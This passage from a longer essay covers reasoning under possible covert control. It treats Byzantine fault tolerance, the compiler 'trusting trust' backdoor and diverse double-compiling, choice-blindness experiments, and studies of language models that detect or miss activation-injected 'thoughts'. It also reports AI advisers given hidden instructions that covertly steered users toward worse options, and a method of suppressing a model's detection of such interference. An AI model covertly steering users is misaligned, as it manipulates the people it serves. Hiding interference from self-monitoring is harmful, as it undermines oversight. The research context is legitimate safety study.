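The strength of the evidence also depends on a controller's likely purpose. The board assumed that control was equally likely whether or not the treasurer was guilty, but if the bookkeeper took the money, she had a strong motive to make him look guilty. Suppose the chance of control is 10 percent if he is innocent and 1 percent if he is guilty. The report then multiplies the odds of guilt by only about 9. If someone was more likely to fake evidence against a guilty treasurer, as a police officer convinced of his guilt might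 be, the two figures could be reversed, and the factor would be about 83. The chance that a controller would have produced the report if the treasurer were innocent limits how strong the evidence can be.

Limits on the controller help the board in a similar way. A controller who wanted to protect an outsider might have been equally willing to frame the treasurer, the chairman or the bookkeeper. He would then have produced a report against the treasurer only one time in three. With a 5 percent chance of control, this raises the factor from 18 to about 49.

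Knowing which way a controller would distort the evidence helps more, at least with evidence that points the other way. If the board is sure that any controller would have suppressed whatever cleared the treasurer, a staff calendar that gives him an alibi must have got past the controller or come from an investigator nobody controlled, so it keeps its full strength as evidence. If the board knew exactly how a controller distorted things, it could correct for the distortion, just as someone who knew that the surgeon had set Truetemp's device five degrees too high could subtract five degrees from his readings. The board could even use an investigator who always accused the wrong one of two suspects, though it is much harder to see how the investigator could use that fact about herself.

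Gunn and colleagues illustrate weaker kinds of control with a Roman pot dug up in Britain. A laboratory tests it for a trace element found in British clay, but a few potters added the element themselves, and their pots usually test positive wherever they were made. If half of those altered pots are British, the probability that this one is British first rises over a long run of positive tests, then falls back to 50 percent. If 80 percent are British, it settles at 80 percent. If the test still works slightly on altered pots, the probability dips and then climbs toward certainty, as enough results accumulate to reveal the small difference between British and foreign ones. In the same way, a patient investigator could discover the truth despite a controller who cannot quite stop it from affecting what she finds.

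### Random and coordinated faults

People often deal with unreliable sources by consulting several and going with the majority. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), John von Neumann worked out how far this could go in machines. He imagined building three copies of a network and feeding their answers into a component that passes on the majority answer.

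If each of three copies is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. If the component that counts the votes also fails 1 percent of the time, the final answer is wrong 3.7 percent of the time, which is still a large improvement. Von Neumann showed that voting components must fail less than one time in six for this to work. Above that rate, repeated rounds of voting drift toward answers no better than a coin toss.

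The protection from a majority vote depends on the copies failing independently. If there is a 10 percent chance that one controller has corrupted all three copies, the vote will be wrong 10 percent of the time, just as a single copy would be. If the controller has corrupted two copies, it decides every vote, and the sound copy looks like the faulty one.

Von Neumann knew that errors could be correlated without anyone arranging it. He warned that where signals loop back to the component they came from, a machine may retain its errors and keep repeating them. To keep errors scattered, his design carried each message on a large bundle of lines and shuffled the lines between stages. He also acknowledged that it was unrealistic to assume every component had the same constant chance of error.

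*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) instead allows for the worst possible faults. In its scenario, several generals have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of them may be traitors, who can tell any lie to anyone. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent.

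If a commander and two lieutenants must agree on an order, a single traitor among them can prevent it. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". The second lieutenant may be lying, or the commander may have given them different orders. The first lieutenant gets the same two messages either way, so he cannot know whom to believe. With a third lieutenant, the lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority, and one traitor can no longer make the loyal ones follow different orders. In general, more than two thirds of the group, including the commander, must be loyal.

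The requirement becomes much easier to meet if the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures. The second lieutenant then cannot misreport the order, because he would have to show it with the commander's signature. Loyal generals can reach agreement however many traitors there are. A bank statement in a sealed envelope would give the board similar protection, since the investigator could not change it before passing it on.

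Lamport and his colleagues also show that how secure a signature must be depends on whether someone is trying to forge it. Multiplying the message by a secret number can be enough to guard against random malfunction, since a broken machine would produce a valid signature only by luck. Guarding against a deliberate forger takes real cryptography. They say that the only way to protect a system with fewer resources is to assume something about how it fails, for instance that a computer may go silent but will never give a wrong answer. The investigator makes a similar assumption whenever she decides that a controller might hide a page but would not forge one.

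The solutions in "The Byzantine Generals Problem" ensure that the loyal generals agree on an order, but not that the order is a good one. If the commander is a traitor, they may all faithfully carry out a terrible order. Likewise, three honest auditors working from the same forged ledger will agree with one another and be wrong.

### A second program, made by someone else

Computing has a problem that closely resembles the investigator's. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, which a computer can run. Compilers are programs too, and programmers usually use one version to build the next. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a danger that Paul Karger and Roger Schell had raised ten years earlier. A corrupted compiler could put hidden behaviour into the programs it built, including new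 versions of itself. The source code for all of them would look clean, so reading it would not reveal the problem. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source code would not remove the hidden behaviour either, because the corrupted compiler would be doing the rebuilding.

A standard test for a compiler is to use it to build itself, use the result to build itself again, and check whether the two results match. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, points out that this test catches many accidental errors, but that a corrupted compiler can pass it because the corruption copies itself into both versions.

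Wheeler's own method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler made by other people. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler supposedly built itself from its own source code. The tester first compiles that source code with the second compiler. The resulting executable will look different from the suspect, because two compilers translate the same source code differently, but it should behave the same way. The tester then uses this new executable to compile the source code again. If the suspect has not been tampered with, this second result should match it bit for bit.

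A corrupted compiler would pass only if the second compiler introduced the same corruption. Wheeler formally proved that, under certain assumptions, a match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. He tried the method on four compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted. Someone still has to read the source code, because a match does not show that it is harmless. A mismatch shows only that something went wrong, and the cause might be an innocent error in the second compiler.

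The main assumption of Wheeler's test is that nobody has set up the second compiler, the computers used for the test, or the program that compares the results to affect the outcome. Testers need good reason to believe this, and the test itself cannot provide it. The second compiler can be slow, or even malicious in ways that do not affect the test. If testers repeat the procedure with other compilers, an attacker would have to corrupt every one of them.

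Wheeler considers an objection based on an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers worked separately on the same task. Their programs tended to fail on the same inputs, probably because some parts of the task were hard for everyone, so working separately does not make errors independent. Wheeler replies that hardly anyone would write a self-copying corruption by accident, let alone the same one twice. This seems right, and it means that two checks can share errors without sharing a controller, or the reverse. Two auditors who trained at the same firm may miss the same errors even though nobody controls them both. Two auditors from different countries may be less likely to make the same mistakes, but both may be taking bribes from the bookkeeper.

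The investigator could copy Wheeler's method fairly closely. She could write down how she decided which payments were suspicious and give those instructions to an auditor she did not choose. He would get the records directly from the bank and apply her instructions. If his list differed from hers, someone might have altered her ledger or her judgment. If the lists matched, she would still need someone to decide whether the instructions made sense.

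She could also make the check hard to prepare for by picking payments at random. Suppose the bank has records of 200 payments that the controller cannot change, and he has altered 20 of those payments in her ledger. If she compares 30 randomly chosen entries with the bank's records, she has only about a 3 percent chance of missing all the altered ones. She should use dice to choose the entries, because a controller who has steered her attention for four months might also steer her away from the ones he altered.

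### Reading the result

The investigator eventually has to read the auditor's answer with the mind she suspects. Von Neumann noticed the same difficulty in machines whose final answer comes out of a single component, since the whole machine can be no more reliable than that component. He avoided it by using bundles of lines, so that no single component produced the final answer. Gacs (1989), in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, remarks that a computer that works one step at a time must have some part that is exempt from faults, so a computer with no such part has to do a great many things in parallel. The investigator can consult many people, but she still makes the final judgment with her own mind, and that judgment can be no more reliable than her mind is.

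How much this weakens the check depends on how often a controller could make the investigator misread the result. Suppose again that the chance of control is 1 percent, that the auditor's check would catch control 90 percent of the time, and that it always passes sound work. If she would read the result correctly even under control, a pass lowers the chance of control to about 0.1 percent. If a controller could make her misread half of the auditor's failure reports as passes, she would see a pass 55 percent of the time under control, and seeing one would lower the chance only to about 0.55 percent. If he could make her see a pass every time, the chance would stay at 1 percent and the audit would not help her.

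She can improve her position by making the answer easy to read. Getting someone to accept a weak argument on page 40 of a report is much easier than getting her to read "the totals differ" as "the totals agree". Wheeler's method has this advantage because it ends by comparing two files, which are either identical or not. She could ask the auditor for a one-word answer and have him say it aloud in front of her colleague.

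Or, before the auditor starts, the treasurer could ask him to report to the board, and ask the board to take her off the case if the lists differ. This would give her some protection even if she could no longer recognise a failed check, because the outcome would not depend on her reading of it. The board would be relying on its own judgment and the auditor's, so it would have to consider how likely it was that the same controller had also subverted them.

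She still has to decide what to believe. To know how much the auditor's answer should reassure her, she needs to estimate how likely she would be to misread it if she were being controlled, using the same mind. Counting the times she has read results correctly would not give her the figure, because she would be judging those too. Ord and colleagues observe that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, because that would take a further argument about the first one. If a controller could make her misread anything, no result she reads can lower her estimate of the chance that he exists, but that does not make the chance large. If her estimate was 1 percent before she hired the auditor, it is still 1 percent after she reads that the lists agree.

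## Experiments on whether people and machines notice interference

The calculations above used invented figures for how often a controlled reasoner would catch the controller. Experimenters can measure such rates by deliberately interfering with someone and counting how many of the changes she misses, since they know exactly what they did.

### Switched choices

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had just rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

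People noticed 46 of the 354 switches immediately, or 13 percent. Including those they mentioned in a later interview, they noticed no more than 26 percent. Most people defended a choice they had not made, and raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the rejected woman had. Others revealed their real reasons, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn. Psychologists call the failure to notice the switch *choice blindness* and the sincere invention of reasons *confabulation*.

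The card trick deceived people without affecting their memory or judgment. The false information was about themselves, so their own memories could have corrected it.

Later experiments found very different rates of noticing. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34 percent of switches between neutral faces but only 18 percent between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people caught 40.5 percent of the changes made to ratings they had given. They did better with practice, catching 35 percent of the first changes and 47 percent of the third. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10 percent of switches at the time but reported more than half when asked afterwards. Children choosing toys noticed more than half straight away.

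The gap between the two adolescent figures suggests that some people notice and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, using a computer that switched eight of each person's 30 choices. In the first version, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56 percent of the switches as they happened. When later shown all 30 pairs and asked which ones the computer had switched, they identified 83 percent of the switches they had not reported and wrongly picked only 3 percent of the other pairs. Even when they had said nothing, their pupils had widened at the switched photographs, as pupils do at a surprise.

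The evidence of silent detection is weaker for faces like those in the 2005 experiment. When 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, they later identified 29 percent of the switches they had not reported at the time, and wrongly picked 9 percent of the unswitched pairs. Their pupils also widened, but pupils might react without the person knowing that anything is wrong. Grassi and colleagues think this unlikely and call their evidence conclusive. That description seems fair for the colour photographs but too strong for the faces.

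When Grassi and colleagues asked people why they hadn't reported the switches, many said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the switches were part of the experiment. This tendency to explain away interference would help a controller, because an investigator could notice a discrepancy the controller had caused in her notes and blame it on tiredness.

Warnings may do less than hoped to help people notice interference. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* tested 119 people under four warning conditions. Across all conditions, people noticed 19 percent of the changes to their identification decisions at once and 61 percent eventually. Warnings helped people notice sooner, but not more often.

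### Hypnosis, brain stimulation and paralysis

A hypnotist can interfere with a person's judgment. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised highly suggestible people and told them to feel a flash of disgust at an ordinary word, either "take" or "often", and to forget the instruction. The participants then judged wrongdoing more harshly when its description contained their word.

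One description contained no wrongdoing. A student council member called Dan picks discussion topics that will interest both students and professors. Some people who read their word in this story condemned Dan anyway, and one explained that he seemed to be up to something. Like an investigator with a planted grudge, they didn't know the cause of their feeling and found a reason to fit it. But Wheatley and Haidt chose people for their suggestibility and set out to measure moral judgment, so we can't infer from their results how often people in general would notice the interference.

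Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, produced an even more direct effect by electrically stimulating the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, made patients strongly want to move a hand or foot, or to speak. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move, but they firmly denied having done so.

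These patients' sense of having acted did not match what they did, and an investigator's sense of having checked something might be wrong in the same way. But when the surgeon Wilder Penfield had earlier made patients' hands move by stimulating the motor cortex, they told him that he had caused the movement. Whether interference feels foreign seems to depend partly on where it is applied. Seven patients are too few to estimate how often such false beliefs occur, and a false belief about moving a hand is much simpler than a false belief about having checked an argument.

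Brain damage can have a similar effect without any controller. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people cannot move their left arm and sincerely insist that they can. Roland Vocat and colleagues (2010) followed 58 patients with such strokes and found this unawareness in 32 percent of them in the first days, 18 percent after a week, and 5 percent after six months.

Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues (2008) compared four patients who were unaware of their paralysis with four who knew about it, placing a lifelike rubber hand where each patient would expect to see the paralysed one. When patients tried to raise their own hand, the unaware ones were more likely to claim that it had moved, although the hand in front of them stayed still. They made this mistake less often when they expected the experimenter to move the hand. Their intention to move seems to have overridden what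 they saw, so looking was a poor check. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2009) later showed a different patient a video of herself, and she immediately and permanently recognised her paralysis. This is encouraging because she accepted outside evidence that contradicted her own experience, but one case is not enough to tell how often this would work.

### Covert persuasion

The controller in the investigator's case is supposed to have worked on her for months. The experiment closest to that in length is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had a single conversation in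 which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Secrecy made the chatbot much less persuasive here, because the covert version had to wait for an opening while the open one could go straight to the argument. The result is reassuring about how far such a controller can push people, but the small shift is not evidence that anyone noticed the pushing.

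Covert steering worked much better in an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). In the experiment, 233 people chose among four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of their AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. Those advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer that option by 5 to 8, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

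Most people still called the steering advisers helpful. In the emotional decisions, 86.5 percent found one of the steering advisers helpful, compared with 87.2 percent for the neutral one. This is weak evidence about whether people noticed the steering, since someone could spot a bias and still find the advice useful. The results of the two experiments may differ so much because people already had views on the economic policy but were asking for help with the other decisions. If so, an investigator would be easiest to steer before she has a suspect.

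### Inserting a thought into a language model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, allow a more exact experiment, because researchers can read and change the numbers inside them. As a model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, through a series of layers. To isolate the concept of bread, a researcher records the activations at one layer while the model processes a request about bread, and subtracts the average activations for requests about other words. The difference is a pattern that represents bread. The researcher can add it while the model is doing something else:

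new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

At a high enough strength, the model starts to write about bread.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told several versions of Anthropic's model Claude that a researcher might insert a thought, then asked whether there was one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if it named the right concept and reported an inserted thought before naming it. The order mattered because a model that first wrote "bread" could work out from its own words that something had happened.

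Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. None of the standard models gave a false alarm in 100 trials with nothing inserted. Models usually missed weak insertions and produced confused text after strong ones. In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted "ocean" and the model replied that it detected no inserted thought and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

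These figures depend heavily on the warning. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, inserting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent. But only 2 out of 50 answers gave any sign that the model had detected the concept itself.

Lindsey also tried a version of the switched-photograph experiment. He put the word "bread" into one of the model's answers, where it made no sense, and asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from just before the word, the model accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. An experimenter who can alter both the record of an intention and its outcome can remove the mismatch that would have revealed the switch. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*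 (2026) reports a similar result in smaller models. When researchers changed a model's record of what it had asked for, the model failed to detect the change and defended the false request.

Other researchers have repeated the insertion experiment on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an insertion in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent answers and Llama in 4 to 32 percent. Neither model gave any false alarms, in 30 trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama.

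Even at the best layer, the models named the concept correctly less than 14 percent of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 75 percent of cases, whatever the researchers had inserted. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess a likely word. They compare this to how people invent reasons for their own behaviour.

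### What the models are detecting

Adding a pattern might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. In a much smaller model, though, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift toward yes explained the whole effect.

Lederman and Mahowald's results fall in between. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that someone had inserted a thought into a different model as into itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it said yes to the real question more often than to any of these, so a bias toward yes cannot fully explain its answers. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) avoids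 this bias by altering a model's answer and checking whether the model reacts unprompted, without asking a yes-or-no question.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a problem that matters more for the distinction between deceived and subverted reasoners. In Lindsey's experiment, the only unusual trials were those with altered activations, so a model could answer correctly by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that anyone had changed its internal state. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept.

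Models that had done well on the original test often labelled these prompts as inserted thoughts. Even when the researchers offered a separate answer for interference through the text, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the original test cannot establish introspection, not that the models lack it. A general sense that something is odd would still give the investigator a reason to call in an auditor, but she would not know from it whether to distrust the ledger or her own judgment.

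Some models contain signs of interference that never reach their answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept into the first part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The probability that the model would answer yes was 0.3 percent after an insertion and 0.2 percent without one. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect an insertion, the probabilities rose to 39.9 and 0.8 percent. Readings from the later layers pointed strongly to yes after an insertion, but the last few layers weakened the signal before the model answered.

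The same document made a Llama model less accurate, so the effect is unreliable. Still, the Qwen result resembles the finding that people's pupils widened after a photograph was switched, even when they said nothing about it. Asking a reasoner whether anything is wrong can miss evidence that an outside examiner could find.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how one model, Gemma3-27B, detects an insertion. Many components in the layers just after the insertion react to it and weaken a smaller group of later components that otherwise push the model to answer no. The model's training to refuse certain requests seems to hold detection back. When the researchers removed the pattern responsible for refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Before any training as an assistant, the model said yes about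 40 percent of the time whether or not there was an insertion, so it was not detecting insertions.

An insertion can also change a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes inserting a state that represents pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could read it from the activations at the point where the model formed its answer. They could train the model to name the state without error, but without such training it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, except in one case, where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

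### From detection rates to the perfect controller

Most of these experiments did not use interference designed to be as hard to detect as possible. Macar and colleagues came close to testing this. They inserted concepts as before, but also returned the later components that promote the answer "no" to their undisturbed levels. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Someone who knew how a reasoner detects interference could apparently prevent most of that detection.

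Experiments cannot settle whether anyone could turn off all of a reasoner's ability to notice interference, in every situation. If experimenters found a kind of interference that nobody had ever noticed, this would not prove that nobody could notice it. A long list of successful detections would not rule out the perfect controller of the thought experiments either.

The measured rates are more useful for ordinary controllers. Suppose the investigator notices control one time in five, roughly the rate at which Opus 4.1 noticed inserted concepts, and almost never raises a false alarm. If she starts with a 1 percent chance of being controlled and notices nothing, that chance falls only to about 0.8 percent.

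If the investigator does notice something, the chance that she is being controlled depends almost entirely on her false alarm rate. It rises to about 67 percent if she has one false alarm in a thousand, but only to about 6 percent if she has three in a hundred. Even Lindsey's 100 trials without a false alarm do not settle which rate is closer to the truth, because a model with a 3 percent rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing none. Lindsey could run more trials because he knew when he had inserted nothing, but the investigator cannot count her false alarms because she doesn't know of any week in the past four months that was free of control.

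## How a warning of impaired reasoning should change belief

The colleague's warning that someone might be steering the investigator changed nothing in the ledgers or in her notes on the nine interviews. If they implicated the treasurer before the warning, they still did afterward. Philosophers disagree about whether such a warning should make her less sure that he did it. They usually debate this using the case of a pilot whom no one is manipulating.

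### The pilot's doubt

In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to degree 0.99, but she has to work out which. She does the calculation correctly and concludes that she has enough. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs pilots' reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at that altitude get the right answer only half the time.

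Hypoxia doesn't change how much fuel Aisha has or what her gauges show. Yet it would be reckless of her to head out over the Pacific, and many philosophers conclude that she should no longer be confident that she has enough fuel.

Aisha's situation resembles the earlier case of the red-looking surface under a red light. But the person looking at the surface can still say that its colour gave her a good reason to call it red, and that she responded to that reason properly until she heard about the light. Aisha can't say either thing about her conclusion on fuel, because if she takes the warning seriously, she has to doubt whether her readings ever supported it. The red light also undermines only the belief that the surface is red, whereas hypoxia would undermine whatever Aisha was working out.

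A friend on the ground with the same readings can do the same calculation and stay confident, even if she knows Aisha's altitude, because her own brain is getting enough oxygen. By contrast, the red light would be a problem for anyone who judged the surface by how it looked.

The colleague did not say what kind of interference he meant. A forged ledger would work like the red light and mislead any accountant who relied on it. If someone has instead altered the investigator's judgment, she is in Aisha's position. In that case, an accountant whose judgment has not been altered could go through the same ledger without worrying about the warning.

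### Judging oneself from outside

Aisha might try to dismiss the warning by arguing that her readings show she has enough fuel, that she concluded she has enough, and that the altitude therefore can't have affected her. In her case every step is true. But a pilot with hypoxia could use the same argument, with the same conviction, to defend a wrong answer.

Philosophers who want to rule out this argument usually appeal to the *Independence* principle. Roughly, a person who has reason to doubt a piece of her reasoning must judge how reliable it was without relying on that reasoning. A *calibration* rule then sets her confidence based on that judgment. In Roger White's version, her confidence in a conclusion should equal how reliable she would have expected to be before she worked through the problem. Aisha would have expected to be right half the time, so she should be 50 percent confident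 that she has enough fuel.

In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen applies the idea to a deductive inference. A reliable source tells Alicia that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or both Layla and Lola were. She correctly infers that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was, and is 99 percent confident. Then she learns that someone slipped her a drug that makes people get such puzzles wrong 30 percent of the time. Christensen thinks her confidence should drop to about 70 percent, although the premises guarantee the conclusion and she still believes them.

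To find the right figure, Alicia can ask how likely the conclusion is to be true, given that someone relevantly like her became very confident of it. An outsider could ask the same question, and the hospital's board asked a similar one when it received the investigator's report. Independence therefore in effect requires her to view her own report as the board does. On the board's earlier figures, a 5 percent chance of control would leave her 90 percent confident that the treasurer is guilty, and a 20 percent chance would leave her 70 percent confident.

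Independence still allows her to consider the evidence itself. Christensen imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill and disagree. One knows that the other does badly with sums containing sevens, and the bill has three sevens. This should make the disagreement trouble her less, but she has to look at the bill to know the sevens are there. She may also consider which method she used or how tired she felt. But she may not use the result of her own calculation as a reason to dismiss her friend's answer.

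The investigator may also be able to keep part of what she learned from a piece of evidence. Christensen describes a doctor, Freny, who uses a patient's blood test to rule out one disease by a simple inference and another by complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs only complicated statistical thinking. She can remain confident in ruling out the first disease, but not the second. Similarly, if the investigator learned only that someone had made her dislike the treasurer's manner, she could still trust her addition.

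The colleague's warning has no such limits, so it is hard to know what she may still rely on. Christensen gives the example of Isaac, who loathes his country's president and believes the man is a habitual liar. Isaac knows that loathing may have distorted this belief, so he should discount it. But loathing may also have distorted his estimate of how fair-minded he is, so he should discount the belief further, and Christensen does not know where this should stop. He thinks Independence may have no clear implications for someone who has taken a drug that also impairs how she handles warnings.

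Adam Elga argues that Independence cannot lead to doubt about everything, because a person needs some trusted beliefs from which to judge that the others are unreliable. But a version that tells people to give up any belief they have no independent reason to trust would leave them with very few beliefs. Christensen and Katia Vavova prefer a version that tells people to lower their confidence only as far as they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. This version avoids general skepticism, but awkwardly, it may require the investigator to change her beliefs less when a controller might have altered more of her thinking, because she then has less left from which to argue that he altered it.

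### A planted warning

A controller could also use a false warning to mislead. Suppose the treasurer is guilty and nobody has tampered with the investigator's reasoning. The treasurer starts a rumour that someone has been steering her, and it reaches her through the honest colleague. If she gives up her conclusion because of it, she abandons a sound case because she has been deceived about her own reasoning, even though that reasoning was never subverted.

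She should therefore ask how likely she was to hear this warning if it were false. Suppose she began with a 5 percent chance that someone was steering her. If someone was, her colleague would find out and warn her 40 percent of the time; if not, he would warn her by honest mistake 1 percent of the time. The warning raises the chance of steering to about 68 percent. If there was also a 5 percent chance that someone would plant a warning when nobody was steering her, hearing one raises the chance of steering to only about 26 percent.

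Suppose too that her case would make the treasurer 98 percent likely to be guilty if nobody had steered her, and that it is worthless if someone had, leaving her at her initial one in three. If there were no chance that the warning was planted, she should be about 54 percent confident of his guilt. Including that chance raises the figure to about 81 percent. It should be higher still if a guilty treasurer was the person most likely to plant the warning.

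Under Independence, she cannot dismiss the warning by reasoning that the treasurer is guilty, that a guilty man would want to discredit her, and that he must therefore be behind it. That reasoning relies on the very conclusion the warning puts in doubt, and a controller who had framed the treasurer would want her to think this way.

The investigator needs reasons to suspect the warning that do not depend on her case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* mentions a smirking practical joker who warns a man that he has swallowed a hallucinogenic drug. The man can ignore the warning because of what he knows about the joker. The investigator could ask her colleague who told him and when, and whether that person had recently spoken to the treasurer.

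### Keeping the belief

Philosophers called *level-splitters*, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson, think Aisha should stay confident about her fuel. They say she should base her beliefs about the fuel on her gauges and her beliefs about her reasoning on her altitude. So they think she should believe that she has enough fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support this. This is an example of *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it.

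One argument for this view is that a rule still applies to people who have reason to think they broke it. A driver with a faulty speedometer may have good reason to think he was speeding even though he was within the limit. In the same way, Aisha did what her evidence required, even if she now has reason to think she didn't.

Lasonen-Aarnio adds an argument about rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Suppose the rule is to believe what the evidence supports unless one gets a credible warning. A person could also be warned that she applies the "unless" badly, so the rule would need a further exception, and then another. Either the exceptions never end or they stop at a rule that no warning can defeat. If we must accept such a rule anyway, Lasonen-Aarnio asks, why not accept the one that told Aisha to believe her gauges? This is a difficulty for any complete theory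 of warnings. But even if some rule must be immune to warnings, it need not be the first one that a warning threatens.

Calibration also seems unfair to people who reason well. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz imagine Anton and Ana, who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Only Anton reads it correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60 percent of the time. Under White's rule, each should be 60 percent confident in their own conclusion, regardless of who read the evidence correctly. Sliwa and Horowitz think both should be 60 percent confident in Anton's conclusion, because the evidence supports it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Ana can't follow this advice, because she thinks the evidence supports her own conclusion.

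The main objection to level-splitting is that akratic people seem to think and act absurdly. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a detective who believes that the butler is innocent but also that this belief is irrational. He decides to let the butler go and advises his colleagues to stop him. Horowitz points out that an akratic pilot would have to think herself lucky. If hypoxia kept her confident about the fuel, she should be glad she had it, since clear thinking would have led her away from the truth. She could even use such successes as evidence of her own reliability, which is a form of bootstrapping.

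Still, akrasia may sometimes be reasonable. In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen adapts a case from Zach Barnett about a student called Dara. His professors, respected experts, have convinced him that only deductive arguments can make a belief rational. Dara's belief that his sandwich won't poison him rests on the harmless sandwiches he has eaten, so it is irrational by their theory. The professors agree that such beliefs are nearly always true, and Dara sensibly eats his lunch. He can think his belief irrational without thinking it likely to be false. Aisha can't think this about her own belief, because hypoxia would make her irrational by making her get things wrong.

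Michael Titelbaum rejects akrasia but reaches the opposite conclusion to the calibrators. On his *right-reasons* view, a rational person cannot be mistaken about what rationality requires in her situation, though she may be unsure which situation she is in. If Aisha's readings make it rational to believe that she has enough fuel, it can't also be rational for her to believe that this belief is irrational. A misleading warning should therefore change neither her belief about the fuel nor her view of whether that belief is rational.

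Titelbaum can explain why Anton is better off than Ana, and he doesn't have to defend the detective in the butler case. But he relies on a strong claim, that reflection alone always gives people access to the truth about what rationality requires, and that the grounds it provides outweigh any misleading testimony. Whiting doubts that fallible people always have such grounds, or that the grounds are always strong enough. Titelbaum's view also seems to imply that Aisha may fly a plane full of passengers toward Hawaii, as long as her calculation happens to be correct.

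Level-splitting and right reasons both protect a sound investigator from a planted warning, since the treasurer could not undo her case by starting a rumour. Neither view helps a subverted investigator, because she would sincerely think that her evidence supported her conclusion. If told to believe what her evidence really supported, she would still blame the treasurer.

Christensen agrees with the calibrators about what Aisha should do, but admits that it has a drawback. She ends up nearly certain of two premises but only 70 percent confident in something that follows from them, which violates the laws of probability. He sees this as a dilemma in which a person cannot meet every requirement of rationality, though that need not be her fault. He thinks lowering her confidence is still her best option.

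### Doubt about the rule itself

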